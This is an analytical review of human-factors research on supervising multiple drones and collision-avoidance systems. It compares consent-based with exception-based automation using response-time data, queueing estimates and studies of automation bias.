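The researchers were mainly interested in waiting, the time a drone spent in a state that did not advance the mission and that the operator had to correct. They divided it into three parts. Interaction waiting occurs while the operator is dealing with the drone. Queue waiting occurs when the operator is busy with another drone and turns to this one straight afterwards. Waiting caused by lost situation awareness occurs when a drone needs help and the operator hasn't noticed.

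In an average session, at least one drone was waiting during 346 of the 1,800 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 264 seconds, interaction for 82 and queues for 35. These add up to more than 346 because two drones could wait at the same time for different reasons. The share due to unnoticed problems was 63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one.

Waiting due to lost awareness also had a correlation of −0.89 with the score, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a strong relationship but not as proof of cause. Part of this correlation would exist whatever the operators knew, because the researchers added 30 seconds of waiting for every missed target and 45 for every missed damage assessment, and the same misses lowered the score.

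The lower waiting times under management by exception call for similar caution. Waiting time ran from the start of the arming window until arming began, so a computer that arms the weapon as soon as the rules allow will accumulate almost none. The time saved could matter in a strike with a 20-second firing window, but it comes from automatic firing and doesn't show that the operator managed the drones better.

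Automatic firing could not help with a drone that had flown into a threat area or was circling over the wrong target, because someone had to notice those problems first. The need to notice them limits how many drones one person can supervise. A common estimate of that limit is the time a drone can run unattended divided by the time the operator needs for each visit, plus one. For example, if a drone can run for 90 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, the estimate is 10 drones. If each drone also waits 20 seconds before the operator gets to it, the divisor rises to 30 seconds and the estimate falls to 4 drones.

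Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used simulator data to include waiting times in their prediction of how many drones one operator can control. This reduced the predicted number by up to 67%. Even under management by exception it fell by 36%, mainly because of problems that operators had not noticed. *Automation Architecture* puts one operator's capacity at five drones for a mission against air defences like the simulated one.

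### What the awareness ratings measured

In the MIT experiment, the exception group had the best ratings for understanding the current situation, although people often object that operators with less to do under management by exception will lose track of events. The group's ratings were significantly better than those of the manual group (p = 0.036) and the active group (p = 0.020), but not those of the passive group (p = 0.074). The designs did not differ on anticipating what would happen next.

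The two publications disagree about which measure of awareness produced these results. The researchers sent operators questions through the chat window, such as how many strikes were due in the next five minutes, and had observers rate each session. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues reported that the two measures were inconsistent with each other, so they dropped the questions and used the ratings. A year later, Cummings and Mitchell gave the same p-values but attributed them to the chat questions. The 2005 account is probably correct, because it is more detailed and explains why the questions were dropped.

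The ratings came from four indicators. Two determined the rating for understanding the current situation: the number of times a drone took repeated fire in a threat area without any response from the operator, and the time drones spent circling over targets that they had missed or that commanders had removed. The other two were the number of targets missed through lack of awareness and the share of replanning events that the operator completed. If the computer fires on time, fewer drones circle over missed targets, so the exception group would have received better ratings even if its members had known no more than anyone else.

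The observers' notes give some independent support for the ratings. Operators in the passive and active groups often watched only the timeline and flew drones through threats visible on the map. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed a strike was due, then found the drone was at the wrong target. Operators in the exception group relied less on the timeline because they didn't have to time their own shots.

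However, its members did not seem to have much attention to spare. They took about as long as the manual group to answer the commanders' questions, and longer than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping up with actions someone else is carrying out itself takes mental effort.

### Eight strikes on cancelled targets

Commanders sometimes cancelled a target with a red chat message and an alert sound. Each operator nominally had two chances to strike a cancelled target in the quiet session and three in the busy one. Operators made one such strike in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones, a significant difference (p = 0.034). The number of these strikes did not differ significantly among the designs.

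Mitchell and colleagues do not give the number of wrongful strikes in each group, but a reader can work it out from their statistics. The mean and standard deviation imply that six of the 24 sessions had one wrongful strike and a seventh had two. The reported p of 0.878 is possible only if one group had three strikes, two groups had two each and the last had one. The researchers also state that the manual group had the most and that the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. These statements fit those totals only if the busy session had three strikes in the manual group, two in the exception group and one each in the passive and active groups, and the single strike in the quiet session was in the passive or active group.

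| Design | What happened if the operator did nothing | Strikes on cancelled targets | Nominal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No strike | 3 | 15 |
| Passive and active together | No strike | 3 | 30 |
| Super-active (exception) | Strike | 2 | 15 |

Mitchell and colleagues counted 13 occasions when the exception group correctly prevented a strike. This count also supports the reconstruction, because 13 plus 2 equals the 15 nominal chances.

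Operators struck 2 of 15 cancelled targets (13%) under exception and 6 of 45 (also 13%) in the three groups where silence prevented a strike. The often-repeated finding that exception led to more wrongful strikes depends on leaving out the manual group and comparing two strikes under exception in the busy session with one in each of the other two groups.

Such a small difference could easily be chance. Suppose the true rates in a busy session were 2 in 9 under exception and 1 in 9 with the timeline alone. An experiment would need about 170 cancelled targets under each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With three cancelled targets per session, that would take nearly 60 operators per design instead of three, and more if some operators are much more error-prone than others.

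Management by exception may still cause more errors than management by consent, even though the difference was not significant. An experiment this small would probably have missed even a doubling of the error rate, which would matter a great deal for weapons.

### Automation bias or a missed message

Cummings and Mitchell interpreted the strikes under management by exception as a possible case of automation bias. They thought operators had become content to let the computer fire and did not check each release against the latest orders. Mitchell and colleagues gave other reasons for the manual group's strikes. Those operators were very busy and, to cope, had developed a routine pattern of scanning the screens that made it easier to fire without thinking. They also usually had little time between the order to abort and the strike.

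Both explanations are reasonable, but three strikes and two strikes are too few to show that the groups failed for different reasons. A simpler explanation for all eight is that the cancellation arrived as one message in a chat window that also held questions and routine notices, and in a busy half hour people sometimes missed it or read it too late. This also fits the strong effect of the busy session. Automation bias could still have contributed, but testing for it would require records of what the operators looked at before each release.

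The errors did take different forms. A manual operator had to click twice to bomb a cancelled target, while under management by exception the bombing went ahead if the operator did nothing. Mitchell and colleagues call all eight "errors of commission", meaning wrong actions. By their own definition, a failure to veto is closer to an error of omission, because the operator left out a needed action.

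Operators used a veto box in only five of the 13 correct cancellations. In the other eight, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps but could be done before the box appeared. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and weren't just reacting to prompts. A system that let operators cancel only through the 30-second box might have produced worse results.

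Sending the cancellation to the computer as well as the operator would have removed much of the danger under either rule. The computer in the simulation followed an outdated strike plan until the operator corrected it, but it did not misidentify anything.

### Consent to fire was never tested

*Automation Architecture* cites the MIT work to claim that management by exception can improve performance and that performance can fall dramatically under management by consent when workload rises. The second claim depends on treating the level 4 active design as management by consent, although that design never proposed a shot for the operator to approve. Mitchell and colleagues left out level 5, the level that matters for comparing the two rules, because they considered it similar to levels 4 and 6.

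The passive and super-active groups give the cleanest comparison in the experiment, because they had the same timeline and differed mainly in who did the arming and firing. The super-active group, which used management by exception, did not score significantly better than the passive group, and in the busy session it had two wrongful strikes to the passive group's one. Mitchell and colleagues thought the passive design probably offered the best balance because it had no major drawback. Their summary of the report gives a worse impression of management by exception, linking it to a greater number of "catastrophic events" in which a drone destroyed a "friendly target". The summary does not mention that the manual group had even more of these events or that they involved cancelled targets.

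In the passive design, the drones reported when they were ready to arm or fire, but the operator still had to start each action, so even this design was not quite management by consent. An operator who only has to approve a proposal may give the decision less thought than one who has to select a drone and press the buttons.

An experiment by Dunlap and colleagues suggests that this concern is justified, since requiring approval did not by itself ensure that operators checked the plans they approved. *Automation Architecture* describes how operators supervised four, six or eight combat drones that proposed plans, including target assignments and routes. The operators could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. Because the proposals were usually correct, operators got used to accepting them automatically, and the drones destroyed more non-targets at the higher levels of automation.

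### How reliability and workload change the result

The proposals in these experiments were wrong for different reasons. In Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's experiment, the decision aid could make mistakes, so people had a reason to examine each proposal. In the MIT simulation, the computer applied its rules correctly but didn't know about a cancellation. Operators who had watched it fire correctly many times had not learned how it would behave after a cancellation.

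Checking a fallible aid can use up the time that automation was supposed to save. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises several years of Air Force research, including an experiment in which participants supervised one or three drones and chose routes with three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time verifying an aid that they knew could be wrong. This is the opposite of complacency, and it suggests that people decide how much to check an aid based on what they know about it. A time window based on how fast operators approve reliable proposals may therefore be too short when proposals need scrutiny.

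Workload affects how many requests go unanswered, and so how much the default action matters. In the quiet MIT sessions, where operators probably left few requests unanswered, the designs performed about equally well. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that workload rose and performance worsened when a planner offered operators new plans at a high rate. A system that frequently asks for consent may therefore cause some of the unanswered requests that hurt performance under management by consent.

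In the MIT experiment, some overloaded operators concentrated on a few drones and ignored the rest, while others tried to keep up with all four and missed most of their deadlines. Concentrating on a few worked better. One operator managed two drones well but left another circling for more than seven minutes, so that it missed its three remaining targets. The chance that an operator answers can therefore be close to normal for one drone and close to zero for another at the same moment, so a single veto window based on the average would suit neither.

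### Sensor tasks and mixed levels of automation

Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for operators who switch from one drone's camera to another's. The display pulled back to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet above the second drone, then flew down to its camera view instead of cutting straight to it. In the automatic version, the display paused at the high view for two seconds and descended on its own. In the semi-automatic version, the operator could look around from above and press a button to start the descent.

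The transition helped people decide where to point the new camera, and the results favoured leaving the operator in control of the middle stage. This advantage on a sensor task may have come from the extra time that operator control allowed at the high view, rather than from consent itself. Ruff and Calhoun note that a longer automatic pause might work as well. The automatic version had no veto, so the experiment compared consent with fully automatic action and not with exception.

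Two further experiments in the same programme are relevant to giving each of a drone's tasks its own rule. Participants first assigned new imaging tasks to the drones and then changed the routes to suit. Each step could have low automation, with more selections by hand, or high automation. People completed both steps faster when the levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. The participants had reported fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Performance was again worse when the levels differed, which Ruff and Calhoun attribute to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about the automation's current setting.

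These levels were not consent and exception, so the result applies to the two rules only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to concern a designer. If a drone changes its route by default but needs approval to turn its camera, an operator who mixes up the two might stay silent, believing the camera will turn, or ignore a route change, believing nothing will happen. The cost model favours different rules for tasks with different costs, but it leaves out this confusion. A small expected saving from a separate rule might not justify the risk of confusing the operator.

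Roth and Schulte used a different set of levels for a planning agent that helps a helicopter crew respond to requests during a mission. At the manual level, the crew decides on a request and fits it into the mission plan without help. At the next level, "interaction by alternatives", the agent offers several solutions but does not evaluate or compare them. The two remaining levels are "interaction by selection" and "interaction by proposal". The scale describes how much help the agent gives with a decision. A designer could add either default action to such a proposal, so comparing the four levels can show how much advice is useful but not what should happen when the crew doesn't answer.

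To isolate the effect of the rule, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same screen, proposals and deadline, and change only what happens when the deadline passes. Enough of the proposals would have to be wrong to measure how often people catch the errors, and the deadline would have to be short enough that some proposals go unanswered.

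## How fast operators answer

The number of requests that go unanswered depends on how long the veto window is compared with the time operators need to answer. In published experiments, average response times range from about 2 seconds for a pilot moving a control stick after a collision alarm to about 30 seconds for the second of two simultaneous alerts. Most of that range seems to come from what the operator has to do to answer and what else needs attention at that moment.

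### Accepting or rejecting a new route

*Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004) reports the measurement closest to the radar example. Twenty-four cadets at the US Air Force Academy supervised three simulated drones in one eight-minute trial and five in another. The computer occasionally proposed a new route for one of the drones, which the cadet had to accept unless it passed through a threat area or crossed another drone's route. Cadets took an average of 6.10 seconds to answer with three drones and 7.70 seconds with five.

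The cadets took longer to respond to unidentified aircraft than to new routes, even though the aircraft were their first priority and the routes their second. Responding to an aircraft took 8.48 seconds with three drones and 11.87 with five. The cadets had to click a red icon, type a code word and confirm it. The typing was the same in both trials, so they probably spent the extra 3.4 seconds noticing the icon or finishing something else first.

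In another task, cadets had 10 seconds to click a green light that had turned yellow and copy a sequence of numbers. They succeeded 91% of the time with three drones and 71% with five, so the failure rate roughly tripled. Average response times on the other two tasks rose by only 26% and 40%. When there is a deadline, a small rise in the average response time can push many more of the slowest answers past the limit. The light also ranked fourth of five priorities, so some cadets may have chosen to ignore it.

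Operators in the field would probably be slower than the cadets, who had practised until they made no mistakes, worked in a quiet room and had no drones break down. The cadets also had to check only two things about a proposed route, both visible on the map. Nelson and colleagues suspected that with emergencies in flight, one person might be able to manage only two or three drones.

### Collision alerts that time out after five seconds

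Kenny and Fern studied a much shorter time limit in *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*. At NASA's Ames Research Center, six licensed pilots each flew one simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. A collision-avoidance system sometimes issued a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend at once. Pilots of crewed aircraft have five seconds to respond to such an advisory.

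The pilots worked under four conditions. In two of them, they entered the new altitude themselves, either by editing the next waypoint or through a control panel that was supposed to be quicker. Under management by exception, a box showed "Accept" and "Reject", and if the pilot clicked neither within five seconds, the drone changed altitude, as in design C of the radar example. In the last condition, the drone changed altitude without requesting approval.

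| | Waypoint editing | Control panel | Exception | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 10.75 s | 12.20 s | 3.45 s | Not measured |
| Advisories answered | 86% | 74% | 96% | Not measured |
| Advisories followed | 74% | 64% | 90% | Not measured |
| Physical demand, out of 10 | 3.43 | 2.57 | 2.21 | 2.29 |
| Time pressure, out of 10 | 6.00 | 3.50 | 4.43 | 3.93 |

The 3.45 seconds can't be compared directly with the other two times because the timeout caps it. When pilots entered the altitude themselves, nothing cut off slow answers. Suppose four pilots would answer in 3 seconds and a fifth in 15. Without a timeout, they average 5.4 seconds. With a five-second timeout, the same pilots average 3 seconds if the researchers drop the unanswered alert, and 3.4 if they count it as 5.

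The timeout can also raise compliance. When the box expired, the drone followed the advisory, so an undecided pilot could count as compliant. Kenny and Fern list this among the possible reasons for the high figure. The effect was probably small: if the 4% of advisories without an answer are the ones that timed out, removing them leaves compliance at about 86%, still well above the 74% and 64%. The single click may have mattered more, since some failures in the other conditions occurred because pilots entered the wrong altitude.

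Kenny and Fern's ratings don't support their further conclusion that workload was lower under exception than under full automation, which they give as a reason to keep the operator "on the loop". Physical demand differed by 0.08 points, with standard errors of about 0.7, and time pressure was higher under exception. Neither difference was statistically significant. There may be other good reasons to let a pilot override the automation.

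### One click instead of several

Kenny and Fern did not test a condition in which the system prepared a manoeuvre and carried it out only if the pilot approved. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) tested something very close to this. Sixteen active-duty drone pilots used a newer collision-avoidance system that could also recommend turns. In preliminary tests, pilots who entered the manoeuvre themselves needed about 4 seconds for a climb or descent, 7 for a turn and 9 for both at once. The researchers therefore had the control station fill in the recommended values, so the pilot only had to click "Send".

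The first response then took 2.89 seconds on average, and 97% of first responses came within five seconds. Management by consent was no slower here than Kenny and Fern's management by exception. The pilots and displays differed, so the averages don't show that consent is faster. But they suggest that responses under exception were fast in large part because they took a single click, which a designer can offer under either rule.

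Pilots were less responsive when the system revised its recommended heading. Revisions came so often during a turn that the researchers limited them to one every five seconds, and a typical encounter still produced four or five headings. Pilots followed the first heading in 88% to 98% of cases but later ones in only 51%, often because they were already turning in that direction. An ignored revision has no effect under management by consent, but under management by exception it would take effect by default, even if the pilot had ignored it on purpose.

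Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2023), in *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, recorded even faster responses. Twelve helicopter pilots in a simulated cockpit used a control stick to answer advisories in an average of 2.05 seconds. Smith and colleagues consider this about the fastest response to expect with those controls, because the advisories came in quick succession and the pilots had little else to do. The pilots' commands also didn't have to travel over a radio link to a distant aircraft.

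In a second condition the aircraft began the manoeuvre by itself within one second, and the pilot could override it by moving the stick. Saving that second made no visible difference to safety. The other aircraft came inside the required separation in 68 of 120 encounters with automatic manoeuvres and 65 of 120 with manual manoeuvres, and there were no near-collisions in either condition. Separation failed so often because the pilots had orders to ignore earlier warnings. They switched off the automatic manoeuvre in 8 of the 120 encounters, mostly because they were too close to the ground, which the software could not take into account because it had no terrain data.

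### When the slow answers disappear from the average

Before a resolution advisory, a detect-and-avoid system normally gives a milder caution. This means another aircraft will come too close unless the pilot acts, but there is time to speak to air traffic control first. In the June 2019 test with the "Send" button, pilots took about 17 seconds to answer these cautions. The helicopter pilots answered similar ones in 3.87 seconds, but they had a stick instead of a mouse and keyboard and didn't have to ask a controller for permission. We can't tell from this comparison how much each of those advantages helped.

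Some aircraft in the 2019 test did not broadcast their position, so the drone had to find them by radar, which reached only 6.7 nautical miles. Cautions about these aircraft lasted only about 16 seconds before they turned into advisories, and in 37 of 65 encounters the pilot had not manoeuvred by then. The average response time of 12.78 seconds covers only the remaining 28 encounters. It looks faster than the 17.76 seconds for other aircraft because it leaves out the slower answers, much as the five-second timeout removed them from Kenny and Fern's figure. A designer who took 12.78 seconds as typical and set a 16-second window would find that more than half of the requests expired.

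Sensor range limits how long an operator has to answer. After tests with small drones carrying short-range sensors, NASA (2020) recommended a minimum range of 2.5 nautical miles to leave enough time with a human in the loop. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 300 knots, they meet 30 seconds after detection at that range, or 24 seconds after detection at 2 nautical miles. The drone must also turn within that time.

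### Two alerts at once

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* gives the best measurement of queueing. In it, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had 15 active-duty drone pilots control one, three and five simulated drones in turn. The pilots took an average of 12.14 seconds from alert to manoeuvre with one drone, 15.01 with three and 15.24 with five.

Nearly all of that increase came from events in which two drones needed help at the same time. The traffic display could show the surroundings of only one drone at a time, so the pilot had to switch it to the other before answering. Pilots took 15.05 seconds to answer a lone alert about a drone that was not on the display, and 29.88 seconds when the same kind of alert arrived together with one about the displayed drone. They usually finished with the first drone before starting on the second, and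 some didn't know about the second conflict until it became more serious and set off another sound. The number of drones made no significant difference to response times for single alerts.

Aircraft lost separation in only 3 of 265 conflicts, and a late response caused just one of the three. But pilots fell behind on work that had no alarm. They had to move each drone on after it had circled a site for a set time, and they overran by 16 seconds with one drone, 76 with three and 214 with five. Operators could also miss a countdown that appears silently on a screen, and under management by exception they would learn of it only after the drone had acted.

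### How long it takes to judge a proposal

The pilots responded to collision alerts with little deliberation because they had been told to comply unless they saw a danger. Judging a route or a target can take much longer. In the Air Force routing experiment, high automation reduced the work of building a route, but people took longer overall because they checked the imperfect aid's proposals. Ruff and Calhoun report that in a later experiment, participants became complacent at the high level of automation and missed a routing error after a run of correct routes. A short response time can therefore mean either that the proposal was easy to check or that nobody checked it.

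Rejecting a proposal is also quicker than replacing it. Ruff and Calhoun describe a control mode in which the operator draws a drone's near-term path by bending a line on the map. People typically needed less than a minute, which is fast for a complex path but too slow for the 20 seconds available in the radar example. In that example, the operator could veto the detour but would probably have no time to draw a better one, and the drone would fly on towards the radar.

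Another way to deal with slow responses is to find somebody else who is free. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) tried this in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, with a large team of simulated drones and a few simulated operators. Each open decision had a small program that could move from one member of the group to another, ask for an answer, or decide by itself if waiting became too harmful. The test can show that the method works with slow answers, but not how fast a real operator would respond, because the response times were inputs.

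### Adding up the window

A veto counts only if it reaches the aircraft before the window closes. The operator has to notice the request, deal with anything ahead of it in the queue, judge it and enter an answer, and the answer then has to travel over the link:

$$T_{\text{window}} \geq t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{input}} + t_{\text{link}}.$$

Nelson and colleagues' figure of 7.7 seconds for five drones includes noticing, judging and input. According to Kenny and Fern, a satellite connection adds up to 2 seconds. If the operator answers requests in order, a request with two others ahead of it takes 3 × 7.7 + 2 = 25.1 seconds, which fits into a 30-second window. With three ahead, it takes 4 × 7.7 + 2 = 32.8 seconds, which is too long. In the radar example, with its 20-second window, the operator can answer a request in time only if there is at most one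 ahead of it (17.4 seconds).

The 7.7 seconds may already include some queueing. The cadets had five tasks, and new routes ranked second, so some probably dealt with an unidentified aircraft before they looked at the route. In that case, the sum includes part of the waiting time twice and is too high.

An estimate based on the average time per request is too optimistic because it ignores variation. Suppose the time per request has a standard deviation of 4 seconds, an invented figure. Three requests in a row then take 23.1 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.9 seconds if the times are independent. Under a normal distribution, about 24% of such sequences would last longer than the 28 seconds available before the link delay, even though the average is shorter. Stroeve's *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* makes the related criticism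 that collision-avoidance testing relies on simulating large numbers of encounters but takes only limited account of how much remote pilots vary.

Noticing is the hardest part to measure because nothing on the screen records when an operator becomes aware of a message. Researchers can get closer by planting a problem at a known time. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a simulated ground robot in a tunnel, and the researchers compared the time of each intervention with the time of a planned failure. A drone designer could run the same test with and without an alarm to find out how many seconds the alarm saves.

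The countdown on the operator's screen should also allow for the link delay, ending early enough for the last possible veto to reach the aircraft. If the screen and the aircraft both count down from 30 seconds and a veto takes 2 seconds to arrive, a veto sent with 1 second left will be too late.

### How busy an operator can be

The length of the queue depends on how much of the operator's time is already taken. Utilisation is the share of time the operator spends on tasks, whether perceiving, thinking or acting. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse above 70% utilisation, and designers sometimes use that figure as a limit. An operator who takes 7.7 seconds per request and has no other work would reach it at about five and a half requests a minute.

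A standard queueing model shows why the limit has to be well below 100%. It assumes that requests arrive at random, one person answers them in order, and the time per request follows an exponential distribution with an average of $s$ seconds. At utilisation $\rho$, the average time from arrival to answer is $s/(1-\rho)$, and the share of requests still unanswered after $t$ seconds is $e^{-(1-\rho)t/s}$. The table uses $s$ = 7.7 and a 30-second window with 2 seconds for the link.

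| Utilisation | Requests per minute | Average time to answer | Answers that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 11 s | 8% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 15 s | 16% |
| 70% | 5.5 | 26 s | 34% |
| 90% | 7.0 | 77 s | 70% |

Raising utilisation from 50% to 70% adds about 10 seconds to the average, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds about 50. Even at the proposed limit, a third of the answers would miss the window, and the default action would apply in those cases. These figures are only illustrative. Real response times probably vary less than the model assumes, and requests that expire leave the queue, which shortens it for the rest. But real operators also have to watch sensors and talk to people.

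Utilisation counts only the time an operator spends working on requests. In the MIT simulation, most of the waiting came from requests that nobody had noticed. Overlooking requests makes an operator appear less busy, so low utilisation doesn't guarantee quick answers.

The number of drones affects an operator's workload mainly through the number of requests they send. At 7.7 seconds per request, five drones that each send one request a minute keep an operator busy 64% of the time, while a hundred that each send one an hour take up 21%. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied work with many drones and infrequent requests, using pilots from the delivery company Wing, whose drones can respond to many unexpected events without human help. The pilots' overall workload, estimated from wearable sensors, did not differ significantly between 25 to 30 drones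 in flight and 80 to 100.

Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make pilots perform worse. Only six pilots flew with the larger number of drones, all in their second session, so practice could have hidden some of the added load. The result also depends on drones that rarely need a response from the pilot, and it can't be applied to drones that need approval for every route change.

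According to DroneLife, research from a July 2025 meeting of a working group on multi-drone operations found that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. A white paper from a group convened by NASA also identifies routine voice contact with air traffic control as a potential barrier to having a few pilots operate many aircraft. If a pilot has to call a controller before answering, a faster screen will shorten only part of the response time.

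Some new designs try to reduce the number of requests instead. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and up to five drones search and return the locations and camera frames of what they find. The developers also derived a simple rule for predicting how long a mission will take, so the operator can choose how many drones to send. They tested the system without human participants, so it is still unknown how quickly anyone would notice and correct a wrong plan.

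## How well operators check proposals

Neither a quick approval nor silence shows that the operator checked the proposal. Most evidence on checking comes from airline cockpits, laboratory tasks and recorded drone missions, so it applies only partly to live drone control.

### Airline pilots who consented to hidden conflicts

The main evidence that consent can fail comes from *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001). Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents under management by consent while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on route, altitude or speed. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or intervene. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display design.

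Olson and Sarter define the conflicts in an earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot didn't expect or want. The drone examples below are invented.

| Conflict | What is wrong | What it might look like on a drone |
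|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The instruction breaks a regulation or another constraint on the flight | The new route crosses a no-fly zone |
| Impossible goal | The instruction doesn't fit the aircraft's current state | An order to "descend" to an altitude above the drone |
| Automation does less | It leaves out part of the job | The drone turns but keeps its old arrival time |
| Automation does more | It adds a change that nobody asked for | The drone turns and also deletes a planned camera pass |
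| Automation does it differently | It uses an unexpected or undesirable method | The drone avoids the threat by climbing instead of turning |

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worse at detecting implementation conflicts than goal conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a 757 pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight management computer deletes the altitude restrictions along the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions. The display shows the runway the pilot asked for, so nothing prompts the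 pilot to look for missing restrictions.

Pilots tend to check automation by looking for the effects they expect. This works when an expected effect is missing, but it gives them no reason to look for an unexpected one. Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts to pilots' difficulty in predicting what the automation would do, combined with poor feedback from the displays. Olson reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect one error still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

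The simulator could load clearances into the autopilot automatically, so pilots didn't have to type them. Pilots who used this feature knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or in the wrong way, for example by troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was faulty. Designers of drone control stations face the same trade-off. In the 2019 collision-avoidance test, pilots answered much faster with the pre-filled "Send" button, but they no longer had to read a number and type it in.

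In a doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. The effect of distrust is surprising, but perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so find it harder to predict. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's mistakes. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

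All of these pilots worked under management by consent, so their failures don't show that management by exception would have been safer. Under exception they would have faced the same hidden conflicts with a countdown running, and time pressure made detection worse. Pilots may also check less well in normal service than they did in the experiment, because every descent in the experiment contained a conflict, which gave them more reason to be suspicious after the first few than they would have on an ordinary flight.

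### Careless approvals and missing vetoes

Research on automation bias began in aviation in the 1990s, with experiments by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues. Olson cites their flight-simulator work as evidence that people who have handed a task to automation often monitor it too poorly to detect problems. A second crew member caught relatively few of the errors because both had much the same view of the situation.

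Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice, for example by carelessly approving a proposal under management by consent. It can also cause errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the automation gave no alert. The two wrongful strikes that operators failed to veto under management by exception in the MIT simulation are closer to errors of omission, although the system did announce the action.

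Wrong advice can greatly reduce the accuracy of even experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

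The combat-drone operators in the experiment by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) also came to approve plans out of habit. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* quotes the researchers as saying that operators "had become attenuated to automatically accepting the usually correct proposals". Dunlap and colleagues had chosen management by consent, so operators had approved even the plans that killed non-targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

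Making the planner more accurate may not reduce wrongful actions, because operators may check its proposals less carefully. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a planner is wrong in 5 of 100 proposals and operators catch 80% of the errors, so that one wrongful action gets through. If a better planner is wrong in only 2 of 100 but operators relax and catch 40% of the errors, an average of 1.2 wrongful actions get through, slightly more than before.

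The choice of rule determines what happens to proposals the operator does not notice. Suppose an operator receives 100 wrong proposals, notices 80, and properly checks half of those. The operator rejects the 40 properly checked proposals and lets the other 40 pass. Under consent, the 20 unnoticed proposals are never carried out, so there are 40 wrongful actions. Under exception, those 20 also go ahead, making 60. But if having to answer every request under consent makes the operator properly check only a quarter of the noticed proposals, the operator approves 60 wrong ones and consent loses its advantage.

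Operators may also feel less responsible for failing to veto a bad proposal than for approving one. Psychologists have consistently found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. This could make operators check less carefully under management by exception, although the studies measured blame, not how carefully people checked.

Some laboratory results probably exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs. But the 757 pilots and the radiologists were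 also experts doing familiar work, so a designer can't assume training will solve the problem.

### Recent experiments on military tasks

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

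In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk of following wrong advice because they include trials where the advice was correct. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The researchers consider the cadets' training a likely reason for the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public, surveyed three years earlier, got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77%. People who were guessing would have had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after an adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed from the public in other ways.

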